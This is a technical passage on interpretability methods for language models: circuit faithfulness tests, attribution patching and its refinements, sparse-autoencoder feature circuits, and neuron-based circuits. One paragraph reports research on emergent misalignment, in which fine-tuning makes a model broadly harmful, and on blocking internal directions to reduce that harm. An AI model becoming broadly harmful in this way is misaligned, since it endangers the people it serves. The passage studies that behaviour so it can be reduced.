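If features A and B combine through AND, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. If they combine through OR, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. If their effects add, each supplies half of the total effect in both the sufficiency and necessity tests. The result of removing A also depends on the rest of the circuit. Under OR, removing A eliminates the whole effect if the circuit contains only A, but changes nothing if the circuit also contains B.

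Real components often fall between these cases. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components made up for about 70 per cent of a lost contribution. At that rate, if a component normally adds 1 to the metric, removing it from the intact network would lower the metric by only 0.3.

These relations also determine which members a circuit can omit without affecting its scores. Chen and colleagues consider a network in which A₁ and A₂ feed an AND, A₃ and A₄ feed an OR, and the output is the sum of the two results. If each result contributes half of the metric, the circuit {A₁, A₂, A₃} has a faithfulness of 1, but its complement score is 0.5 because A₄ keeps the OR active. The circuit {A₁, A₃, A₄} has a complement score of 0, because removing it turns off both the AND and the OR, but its faithfulness is only 0.5 because the AND lacks A₂. Only the full set of four has a faithfulness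 of 1 and a complement score of 0. Searches that aim only for high faithfulness and small size therefore tend to drop backups such as A₄. Methods for recovering both kinds of relation have to combine different interventions.

### Why random sets are needed for comparison

Features overlap, so removing almost any set of them destroys some information. A drop in the metric therefore does not by itself show that the removed components have a special role in the behaviour. For example, if removing 50 chosen features lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points and removing 50 random features lowers it by 25, most of the damage is not specific to the chosen ones.

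The null hypothesis in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) is that a random removal of the same size does as much as the chosen one. The researchers blocked a small set of residual stream directions, rather than SAE features, at three layers during fine-tuning that tends to make a model broadly harmful. They repeated the training with the same number of random directions blocked instead. This reduced harmful behaviour by only 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −7.0 to +7.6.

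But removing the same number of directions does not guarantee removing the same share of a vector's squared length. In that model's 5,120-dimensional stream, ten random directions would capture about 0.2 per cent of a typical vector's squared length, and the chosen directions captured much more. The comparison therefore can't show whether the effect is specific to these directions or would follow from removing any directions that the model uses heavily. The researchers acknowledge this, and that they drew only one random set.

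For SAE features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches the amount removed. It adds random features to a control set R until their joint contribution to the residual stream is about as long as that of the chosen set S:

| ‖Dec(R)‖ − ‖Dec(S)‖ | ≤ τ ‖Dec(S)‖

Dec(S) is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The double bars denote a vector's length, and τ is the permitted relative error. For features, it makes sense to match both the number of features and the vector length, because removing a feature that is off does nothing.

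Sufficiency tests also need random sets for comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets containing the same number of connections, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets. This rules out size alone as the explanation, but the test is easy to pass because a small random set of connections is unlikely to contain the routes that carry the relevant information from input to output.

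### An example with single-token features

Cho, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) ran a large test of individual SAE features with matched controls in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They studied features that respond to one word or token, such as "Manhattan", and its variants. For these features, it is clear in advance that the output to measure is the logit of that same token.

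In their main experiment, Cho and colleagues tested seven combinations of a model and a set of SAEs, using five models of about one to nine billion parameters. They compared each SAE feature's direction with the model's token embeddings and kept the features that matched one token much better than any other. They then ran the models on 4,096 passages of web text. Wherever one of these features was active, they set it to zero by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream, and they recorded the average change in the logit of its matching token.

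The researchers compared each feature with five random controls from the same SAE. The controls were not single-token features, and their average strength when active was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. They measured the controls at the same positions and on the same token's logit. They tested each layer separately and corrected for the number of tests.

The single-token features lowered their token's logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layer tests. This held in all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, but in Gemma-3-1B it held in only 9 of 26 layers with one set of SAEs and 18 of 25 with another.

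Even a small effect could be significant here, because the controls did almost nothing. In Gemma-2-2B, with Google's GemmaScope SAEs, the median change was −0.0024 for single-token features and −0.00006 for controls. A median drop that small hardly shows that the features are necessary, in the sense that the behaviour is lost without them. In Llama-3.1-8B the median drop was much larger, at 0.37.

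Cho and colleagues had selected features whose directions resemble a token's embedding, and removing any such direction might lower that token's logit. The first controls didn't rule this out, so the team ran a second comparison with controls whose directions were as close as possible to the same embedding. Close matches were rare, but the single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average drop was 1.91 for the features and 1.32 for these controls, more than two thirds as large.

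In Gemma-2-2B, removing features from the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's logit 13 to 30 times more, on average, than removing features from the first quarter. But removing early features caused more disturbance in later layers.

Even within the same model, the effect of an ablation depended on the SAE. For the token "al" at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the corresponding feature lowered the logit by 0.38 with the GemmaScope SAE and by 2.72 with another. Cho and colleagues also call the Llama SAE features locally redundant, because 96 to 98 per cent of their tokens stayed near their previous rank when the researchers decoded the residual stream at the ablated layer. But a token with a large lead can keep its rank while its logit falls, so a stable rank is weak evidence that other features compensated for the loss.

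## Estimating each component's effect by attribution

A circuit has to be found before it can be tested, and most searches begin by scoring every component. The natural score is the indirect effect defined earlier, written here for a component a:

IE(a) = m(x_clean | a ← a_patch) − m(x_clean)

The arrow marks the value that researchers set by hand. The result is exact, but each component needs a separate run for each pair of inputs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore estimate the effects and use exact runs, if at all, only to check the highest scores.

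### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, assumes that the metric changes in a straight line as a component's value changes. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

m(a_patch) ≈ m(a_clean) + ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

Subtracting m(a_clean) from both sides leaves the estimate:

IE(a) ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient ∇ₐm is the rate at which the metric changes with a, measured at the clean value. Suppose a plural feature has strength 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers", and the metric rises by 0.9 per unit of strength. Then the estimated effect is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

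One forward pass on each of the two inputs gives both values of every component. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain derivatives, then gives every gradient. Three passes are therefore enough for any number of components. If there is no patch input, Marks and colleagues set a_patch to zero.

Increasing an SAE feature's strength by one unit moves the activation vector x by vᵢ, so the gradient is ∇ₓm · vᵢ. But if the software computes the error node as x minus the reconstruction, increasing a feature changes the error by an equal and opposite amount, so x stays the same and every feature appears to have a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant when they compute the features' gradients.

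### Saturation and integrated gradients

The linear estimate can miss a component's effect when the metric has levelled off at the component's clean activation. Suppose the metric is m(a) = min(a, 1), where a is the component's activation, with a clean value of 4 and a patch value of 0. Patching takes the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at a = 4 is 0, so the estimate is 0 × (0 − 4) = 0.

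Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over N points between the two values:

IE(a) ≈ (a_patch − a_clean) · (1/N) Σ ∇ₐm, at a = αa_clean + (1 − α)a_patch

Marks and colleagues use ten points, with α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9. In the example, these are a = 0, 0.4, 0.8, …, 3.6. The gradient is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the other seven, so the average is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.3 × (0 − 4) = −1.2. This overshoots the exact effect of −1 because three tenths of the points lie where the gradient is 1, but that region covers only a quarter of the path. With more points, the estimate approaches −1, since the integral of a derivative is the change in the function. If only one component moves, the method converges on its exact indirect effect.

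Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects for SAE features and error nodes in Pythia-70M on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was mostly accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so the team used them to find circuits.

The extra accuracy takes more computation. Two components can share a calculation only if neither depends on the other, so the ten steps have to be repeated at each successive stage of the network. A network with a dozen stages needs about 120 backward passes instead of one. Even this figure assumes that all the features at one stage change together, so each estimate is a share of their joint effect. For example, if m = a × b and both values fall from 1 to 0, the separate indirect effect of each is −1, but integrated gradients along the joint path approach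 −0.5 for each.

### Scoring connections: EAP and EAP-IG

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. A block's input is the sum of the earlier outputs that feed into it, so a change in any one of these connections moves the input by the same amount. The gradient for a connection from u to v is therefore simply the gradient at v's input:

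score(u → v) = (u_patch − u_clean) · ∇m at the input of v

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection using one backward pass, then ranks the connections by the absolute value of their estimated effects. The 2023 search by Conmy and colleagues instead measures exact effects one connection at a time. On two of three tasks, EAP was better than this search at recovering the circuits that researchers had previously traced by hand.

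EAP achieved this success with inaccurate estimates. On a task of completing Python docstrings, its scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, and Syed and colleagues infer from this that EAP makes connections look about twice as important as they are. However, a correlation this weak gives a slope of about one half even when the two sets of scores have the same spread. The individual connections they examined are better evidence of overestimation. For several connections from the token embeddings, the metric changed quickly near the clean value and more slowly further from it, so the gradient at the clean value overestimated the total change. EAP can therefore underestimate an effect when the metric's curve is flat at the clean value and overestimate it when the curve is steep there.

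EAP fails when the metric is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the unpatched model's. The divergence is zero in an unpatched run and can't be negative, so the unpatched run is at a minimum. Every gradient there is zero, which makes every EAP score zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed both problems with EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients to EAP. They run the model on blends of the two inputs' token embeddings, z for the clean input and z′ for the patch input:

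score(u → v) = (u_patch − u_clean) · (1/K) Σₖ ∇m at the input of v, on the input z′ + (k/K)(z − z′)

Five blended inputs (K = 5) were enough. Each backward pass covers the whole network, so the number of passes doesn't grow with depth, whereas it does in Marks and colleagues' version. The gradient of the KL divergence is also nonzero on the blended inputs. But blending the input changes every component at once, so even an unlimited number of blended inputs may not give the exact effect of a single connection.

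Hanna and colleagues tested both EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections between heads and blocks. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. Across all the connections, however, EAP's ranking was closer to the exact one. EAP-IG's ranking was better only among roughly the top 50, which matter most for a small circuit. On subject-verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, although the circuit fails without it. This connection is close to where Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching underestimates the effects of SAE features.

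### AtP*: attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses. They studied MLP neurons and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They found two common causes of these misses and developed a method called AtP*, which includes a correction for each.

One cause is the softmax that turns matches between queries and keys into attention weights. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and the first scores 6 points higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. Patching the first token's key makes it score 2 points lower than the second, and its weight falls to 0.119. The softmax is almost flat at the clean value, so a linear estimate gives a fall of only 0.02 instead of 0.88. AtP* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after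 them. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 to the metric directly and subtracts 1.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the linear estimate puts the subtraction at 1.98, an error of 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.02, and the neuron drops far down the ranking. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it blocks the layer that contributes −1.98, the estimate rises to 2.0, so the average stays well above zero. A network with L layers needs L backward passes, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results.

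Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts, and plain attribution patching when scoring neurons over many pairs.

Kramár and colleagues treat all these scores as a first filter. Researchers can measure the exact effects of the top-ranked components and discard any whose effects were overestimated. Components whose effects were underestimated are harder to find. To check for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components and, for each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. They use the differences to calculate an upper confidence bound on the largest effect outside the top group.

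They did not test SAE features, but they point out that sparsity makes exact measurement more practical for these features. In some successful SAEs, only 10 to 20 features are active at a token in a layer of 500 neurons.

### RelP: changing the rules of the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula of attribution patching but replaced the gradient with a different coefficient, ρ:

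IE(a) ≈ ρₐ · (a_patch − a_clean)

The coefficients come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. They still take only one backward pass, which follows modified rules:

- Normalisation steps divide a vector by a measure of its size. RelP (relevance patching) treats the divisor as a constant.
- Activation functions such as GELU multiply their input x by a factor that itself depends on x. RelP holds that factor constant at its clean value.
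- Gated MLPs multiply two signals that come from the same input. RelP halves the gradient through the product, to avoid counting the contribution twice.
- Linear layers keep their ordinary gradient.

The saturation example shows why holding a factor constant can help. At a = 4, min(a, 1) equals a × 1/4. If we hold the factor 1/4 constant, the estimated effect of patching a to 0 is 1/4 × (0 − 4) = −1, which is exactly right. But if we patch a to 2, the same rule gives −0.5, while the true effect is 0. RelP can therefore be wrong where the gradient, which is 0 at a = 4, gives the right answer.

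Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts in eight models. Each cell below gives both methods' correlations with the exact effects, with attribution patching first.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
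| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

The MLP result for GPT-2 Large, 0.006 against 0.956, is the most extreme in the comparison. The two methods are about equally accurate on MLP outputs in Gemma-2-2B, and neither is very accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. The comparison also patches whole layer outputs, which is a much larger change than patching a single feature, and a linear approximation tends to be less accurate for larger changes. The 0.006 result is therefore weak evidence about SAE features, for which Marks and colleagues found attribution patching mostly accurate.

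For features, the evidence for RelP comes from the faithfulness of circuits built from its scores. In Pythia-70M, these circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, RelP did slightly better than integrated gradients for SAE features of MLP outputs, but not for those of the residual stream. RelP used one backward pass where integrated gradients used ten, so it is useful even when it only matches their faithfulness. Its main inconvenience is that researchers have to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

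### The effect of an edge between two features

A feature circuit also needs edges, and the score of an edge should reflect how much of one feature's effect passes directly through another. Let u be the earlier feature and d the later one, and let Δu = u_patch − u_clean. Patching u changes d by about (∂d/∂u)Δu, and this changes the metric by about

effect(u → d) ≈ (∂m/∂d)(∂d/∂u)Δu

That is enough when nothing lies between u and d. But a feature in the residual stream can influence one in the next layer's residual stream through the attention and MLP features in between. The derivative ∂d/∂u includes those routes, which already have edges of their own. Marks and colleagues subtract them:

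effect(u → d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) [∂d/∂u − Σₖ (∂d/∂k)(∂k/∂u)] Δu

The sum runs over every intermediate feature and error node k. Suppose ∂d/∂u is 0.8 and there is one intermediate feature, with ∂k/∂u = 0.6 and ∂d/∂k = 0.5. The route through k contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which leaves 0.5 for the direct edge. If ∂m/∂d = 2 and Δu = 3, the edge's score is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.0, compared with 4.8 if the route through k were included.

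This formula suits the Pythia models, in which attention and the MLP run in parallel. In GPT-2, the MLP also receives the attention output. David, who replicated the method on GPT-2 small and described the results on LessWrong, lists the routes to subtract. If A is a residual stream feature, B an attention feature, C an MLP feature and D a feature in the next residual stream, A can reach D through B, through C, or through B and then C.

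The subtraction must remove each route only once. Suppose all six direct derivatives between these features are 0.5. The total derivative from A to D is then 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.125. The total derivatives from A to C and from B to D are both 0.75, because each includes an indirect route. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.75 for B and 0.75 × 0.5 for C leaves 0.375, which is too low because the route through both B and C is subtracted twice. Using the direct derivative from A to C instead changes the term for C to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which gives the correct result of 1.125 − 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.5.

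Another solution is to block the gradient at the layers in between, so the backward pass never follows the indirect routes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does this for edges between MLP neurons. These direct scores produced more faithful circuits than scores that included the indirect routes. To express an edge as a contribution to the output, the paper divides the amount the source neuron supplies by the target's activation, then multiplies the result by the target's attribution score.

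Error nodes need one more step because each is a vector of 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, and differentiating each number separately would take 512 backward passes. Marks and colleagues instead calculate ∂m/∂d, hold it constant, and differentiate the single number (∂m/∂d) · d, which takes one pass.

An edge score may be correct and still not explain much. David traced five prompts, including "Make America Great". The meaning of the top final feature matched the model's next token for only two of them, and even there the strongest edges came from features with no clear meaning or an apparently unrelated one. Five prompts are a small sample, and he scored single inputs instead of pairs that isolate one property. His result is more a warning that such graphs can be hard to interpret than a test of the estimates.

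### Signs and totals

Attribution scores can be positive or negative, so a component's effects on different inputs can cancel when researchers average them. If a component raises the metric by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is 0 but its average absolute effect is 1. Marks and colleagues average the signed scores, then apply the threshold to the absolute value of the average. Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, which prevents this cancellation.

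The choice matters even more when counting how many components a prediction depends on. Oskin measured this in September 2026 for the neurons and attention channels of his GPT-2-style model. He used each component's direct contribution to the predicted token's logit, which is the component's activation multiplied by how strongly its output vector promotes that token. Unlike an indirect effect, this excludes the component's effects through later components, but the contributions add up exactly to a net total N.

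He ranked the components from the most positive contribution down and counted how many it took to reach 90 per cent of the total. The count depends on which total he used. In an invented example, two components contribute +6 and +4, another 200 contribute +0.1 each, and 200 more contribute −0.1 each. The net total is 10, the positive contributions sum to 30, and the absolute values sum to 50, so the 90 per cent targets are 9, 27 and 45. For the total of absolute values, the components are ranked by size regardless of sign.

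| Total | Count in the invented example | Oskin's median count |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 2 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 172 | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 352 | 23,971 |

Oskin's figures are medians over 115 predictions, and the model has 46,080 components. The gap is so wide because the negative contributions typically add up to about 20 times the size of the net contribution, N. The positive contributions must then total about 21N, and the absolute values about 41N. The two larger targets are therefore about 21 and 41 times the net target, and the components needed to reach them each contribute very little.

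The net count is the number of top components whose contributions add up to 0.9N. The remaining components can still be active. Their positive contributions total about 20N, but the negative ones cancel them. The count of positive contributions measures how widely the support for the token is spread, and the absolute count also includes the activity against it.

Oskin prefers the net count because he regards most of the cancelling activity as routine maintenance of the residual stream. He also notes that the count hardly depends on the threshold, since raising the threshold from 90 to 99 per cent increased the count by only 16 to 25 per cent in the five models he checked. But this is weak evidence that the set is complete, because the running total passes N and keeps rising towards 21N before the negative contributions bring it back down.

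Removing components gives better evidence for ranking them by signed contribution rather than by absolute value. When Oskin removed the top 64 by signed contribution, the predicted token's logit fell by 5.5 times the average change in the other tokens' logits. When he ranked by absolute value, the ratio was 3.2, partly because that ranking includes components whose removal raises the logit. Ranking by absolute value is still useful for finding these suppressors, which is why Hanna and colleagues chose it.

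Even exact contributions do not predict how much the logit will fall when components are removed. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components, the logit fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of their summed contributions, because the remaining components responded to the change. None of these counts include dormant backups.

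## Selecting features by threshold, and the comparison with neurons

The simplest way to turn attribution scores into a circuit is to set a threshold and keep every component that scores above it. Marks and colleagues did this for SAE features in 2024. Their feature circuits were far smaller than the neuron circuits used for comparison, which seemed a strong reason to use learned features. Later results suggest the size of the gap depended on which neurons they chose.

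### The procedure

The method needs a model, a dataset, a metric and a set of SAEs. The dataset contains either pairs of clean and patch inputs or single inputs. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained one SAE for the token embeddings and three for each of the six layers, covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The search then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on both inputs of a pair, and store the strength of every feature and the value of every error node at each token position.
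2. Estimate each node's indirect effect on the metric, using integrated gradients.
3. Average the estimates over the dataset, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a node threshold, ignoring the sign.
4. Estimate the effects of the edges between the remaining nodes, average them too, and keep those that exceed an edge threshold.

Suppose five features have average effects of 0.90, −0.40, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.02. A node threshold of 0.1 keeps three of them, and a threshold of 0.05 keeps four. Neither threshold is inherently correct, so Marks and colleagues tried many and plotted faithfulness against circuit size.

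They average effects differently depending on the text. They treat the same feature at the second and fifth tokens as two separate nodes when all the sentences follow one template, because each position then has the same role in every sentence. In ordinary text, where positions have no fixed roles, they first add up a feature's effects over all positions and then average over examples, so each feature appears in the circuit once. A feature with an effect of 0.3 at one token and −0.1 at another would count as 0.2 for that text.

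The threshold applies to each node separately, so the search does not check how the chosen nodes work together. It can keep several features that carry the same information, and it drops any backup component that has no effect while the network is intact.

### Tests on subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence:

| Task | Example of a clean input | Choice of verb |
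|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

They scored the circuits on new sentences. In Pythia, they scored them only from layer 2 onwards, so the test does not cover the earliest processing of the subject noun.

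Averaged over the four tasks, fewer than 100 feature-circuit nodes recovered most of Pythia-70M's performance, while the same search on neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. In the final version of the paper, published in 2025, Marks and colleagues added Gemma-2-2B, where the gap was wider. About 500 nodes recovered most of its performance, but recovering half took around 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few nodes of the feature circuit eliminated the behaviour, whereas doing the same with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Crowdworkers also rated Pythia's features as easier to interpret than its neurons, and the features in the circuits as easier than randomly chosen ones.

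Node counts make the feature circuits look somewhat smaller than they are, because an error node counts as one node but is a whole vector. In Pythia-70M, a circuit of 90 features and ten error nodes would also contain 5,120 unlabelled numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with single neurons unfair, so they also scored the circuits without error nodes. Without the residual stream's error nodes, which matter most, adding more features did not raise faithfulness above a certain level.

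SAEs of that period lost a good deal of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single leading SAE into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A feature circuit needs SAEs at several layers, which can make the loss worse. Marks and colleagues avoid the loss by keeping the SAEs' errors as nodes in the circuit. They noticed that these error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better, and suggest using this share to measure an SAE's quality.

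These tests ablate nodes, not edges. A high score is therefore evidence that the method found the right features, but not that it connected them correctly.

### A circuit read by hand

Marks and colleagues labelled one such circuit, for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. After "The girl that the teacher sees", the verb has to agree with "girl", although "teacher" is closer. They raised the node threshold to 0.1 to make the circuit small enough to label, which left 86 nodes.

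The labels suggest two pathways. In one, features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural promote matching verb forms in general. The other starts with the same kind of feature but also uses features that detect where a relative clause or prepositional phrase begins and ends. These help move the number information to the end of the clause or phrase, where other features promote a singular or plural verb. The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase overlapped heavily with the circuit for agreement across a relative clause, so Pythia seems to process the two constructions similarly. The circuits for the simple task and for agreement within a relative clause overlapped less with the circuit for agreement across a relative clause.

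A 223-node circuit in Gemma-2-2B had the same two pathways, plus a type of feature that detects whether the noun heading a phrase is singular or plural. These features stay active until the phrase ends and promote the matching verb form throughout.

Both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the model's performance on the task depends on nodes that nobody labelled. The labelled circuit contains the nodes with the largest individual effects, and the other nodes may or may not follow the same two pathways.

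The 86 nodes score low, whereas fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance in the main test. However, the main figure is an average over four tasks, some of them easier. Some of the 86 nodes are also in the embeddings and the first layers, where they do not count toward the score.

### Deleting features to correct a classifier

A stronger test of the feature labels is whether someone can use them to change a model's behaviour predictably. Marks and colleagues tried this with SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender instead of profession.

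They then searched for the circuit behind the classifier's accuracy. The biographies do not come in pairs, so the researchers estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. The circuit contained 67 features. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it promoted, judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, and set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier's final layer on the original biased data, with those features still set to zero.

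They measured accuracy on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On this set, a classifier that ignores gender should predict gender with about 50 per cent accuracy. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
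|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

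In both models, SHIFT removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on gender. In Gemma-2-2B it also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions, but retraining repaired this without bringing the bias back. With retraining, both classifiers performed nearly as well as those trained on balanced data.

Two of the comparisons are less informative than they look. Most features are off on any given text, so a random selection of 55 probably removes very little, and the lack of any effect is unsurprising. The neuron comparison is limited because it used the same kind of neurons as the agreement test. It still seems more telling than the random one, because the researchers could not interpret the neurons and instead used the balanced data to choose which ones to remove, an advantage that SHIFT did not have.

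In Gemma, an existing method that classifies texts only by their similarity to a list of concepts reached 86.7 per cent accuracy in the worst group, which was better than SHIFT without retraining. The people who judged the features had also built the biased dataset, so they knew that gender was the problem. The trial is good evidence that the labels are accurate enough to act on, but it is harder to tell from it how well the procedure works when nobody knows what to look for.

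Marks and colleagues also searched for circuits without choosing a behaviour in advance. They grouped passages of ordinary text by what happened inside Pythia-70M as it predicted the next token, then computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. One group consisted of sequences such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3", which the model has to continue with "4". Its circuit combined general features for counting upwards with narrower ones that detect a repeated word and copy the number that followed it last time, so this apparently single behaviour involved at least two mechanisms. These circuits are still hypotheses, because Marks and colleagues leave their evaluation as an open problem.

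### In-context learning in a larger model

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied the method to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold" and "big → small" on separate lines, for instance, the model should complete "fast →" with "slow". The original method did not work on such prompts, and the researchers had to change several parts of it:

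- They gave each feature one node for each type of token, such as the arrows, the inputs before them and the outputs after them. This keeps apart the different roles that a feature may have at different places in the prompt.
- Their metric covered every answer in the prompt except the first. When they scored only the last answer, features for the task often appeared to harm the other answers, possibly because the prompts are so repetitive that copying mattered more than solving the task.
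- They replaced removed features with zeros instead of averages, because most features are normally off.
- They searched only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18 layers, numbered from 0. The earlier layers mostly process individual tokens, and the attribution estimates were less accurate there.

The researchers also used transcoders for the MLP layers. With these changes, circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6, though they explain only the second half of the computation. When the researchers ablated only in layers 11 and 12, between 10 and 60 nodes were enough for the same score. The number of nodes a circuit needs therefore depends heavily on how much of the network the test ablates. Disrupting a task took several hundred features, compared with a handful for agreement in Pythia.

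The circuits were fairly task-specific. For each task, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the highest-scoring nodes until faithfulness fell to 0.3, then measured the effect on the other tasks. Most were largely unaffected, except for closely related tasks, such as translation from different languages.

Two types of feature stood out. Task-detection features respond to a completed example, and 97 per cent of their activation in the prompts was on output tokens. Task-execution features become active just before an answer is due, with 90 per cent of their activation on the arrows. To test whether the first type drives the second, the researchers removed detection features while holding the attention patterns fixed. The matching execution features became much weaker for most tasks, but the link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning a present-tense verb into its "-ing"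 form. Unlike the agreement experiments, this experiment tests a connection directly.

### Which neurons, and which attribution method

In their comparison, Marks and colleagues use "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream. The word usually means a unit inside the MLP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published in January 2026, repeats the agreement tests with those units.

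The choice between internal neurons and output coordinates matters because each internal neuron adds a vector to the MLP's output. If a behaviour in Pythia-70M depended on a single internal neuron, that neuron's contribution could be spread over all 512 output coordinates. A circuit might then need hundreds of output coordinates to capture the contribution of that one neuron.

Arora, Wu and their co-authors ran the tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model than either model in the original comparison. For each task they ranked components on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top-scoring ones, and measured faithfulness on 40 further pairs. Using internal neurons instead of output coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller, but this alone did not quite match SAE features. Also replacing integrated gradients with RelP, the one-pass method that changes the rules of the backward pass, closed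 the remaining gap. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and complement scores, and about 100 were enough to control much of the behaviour.

They got similar results when they ranked components using single sentences instead of pairs, and further tests on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B supported the same conclusion. So the original finding of 1,500 neurons against 100 features is poor evidence that circuits need learned features. But the new result does not show that neurons are better, because the two papers' counts cannot be compared directly. They evaluated each type of component separately, so the 200 neurons form a circuit for the MLPs only, whereas the circuits of Marks and colleagues also include attention and the residual stream.

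Small sets of neurons can also have far too many connections to read. A circuit built from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

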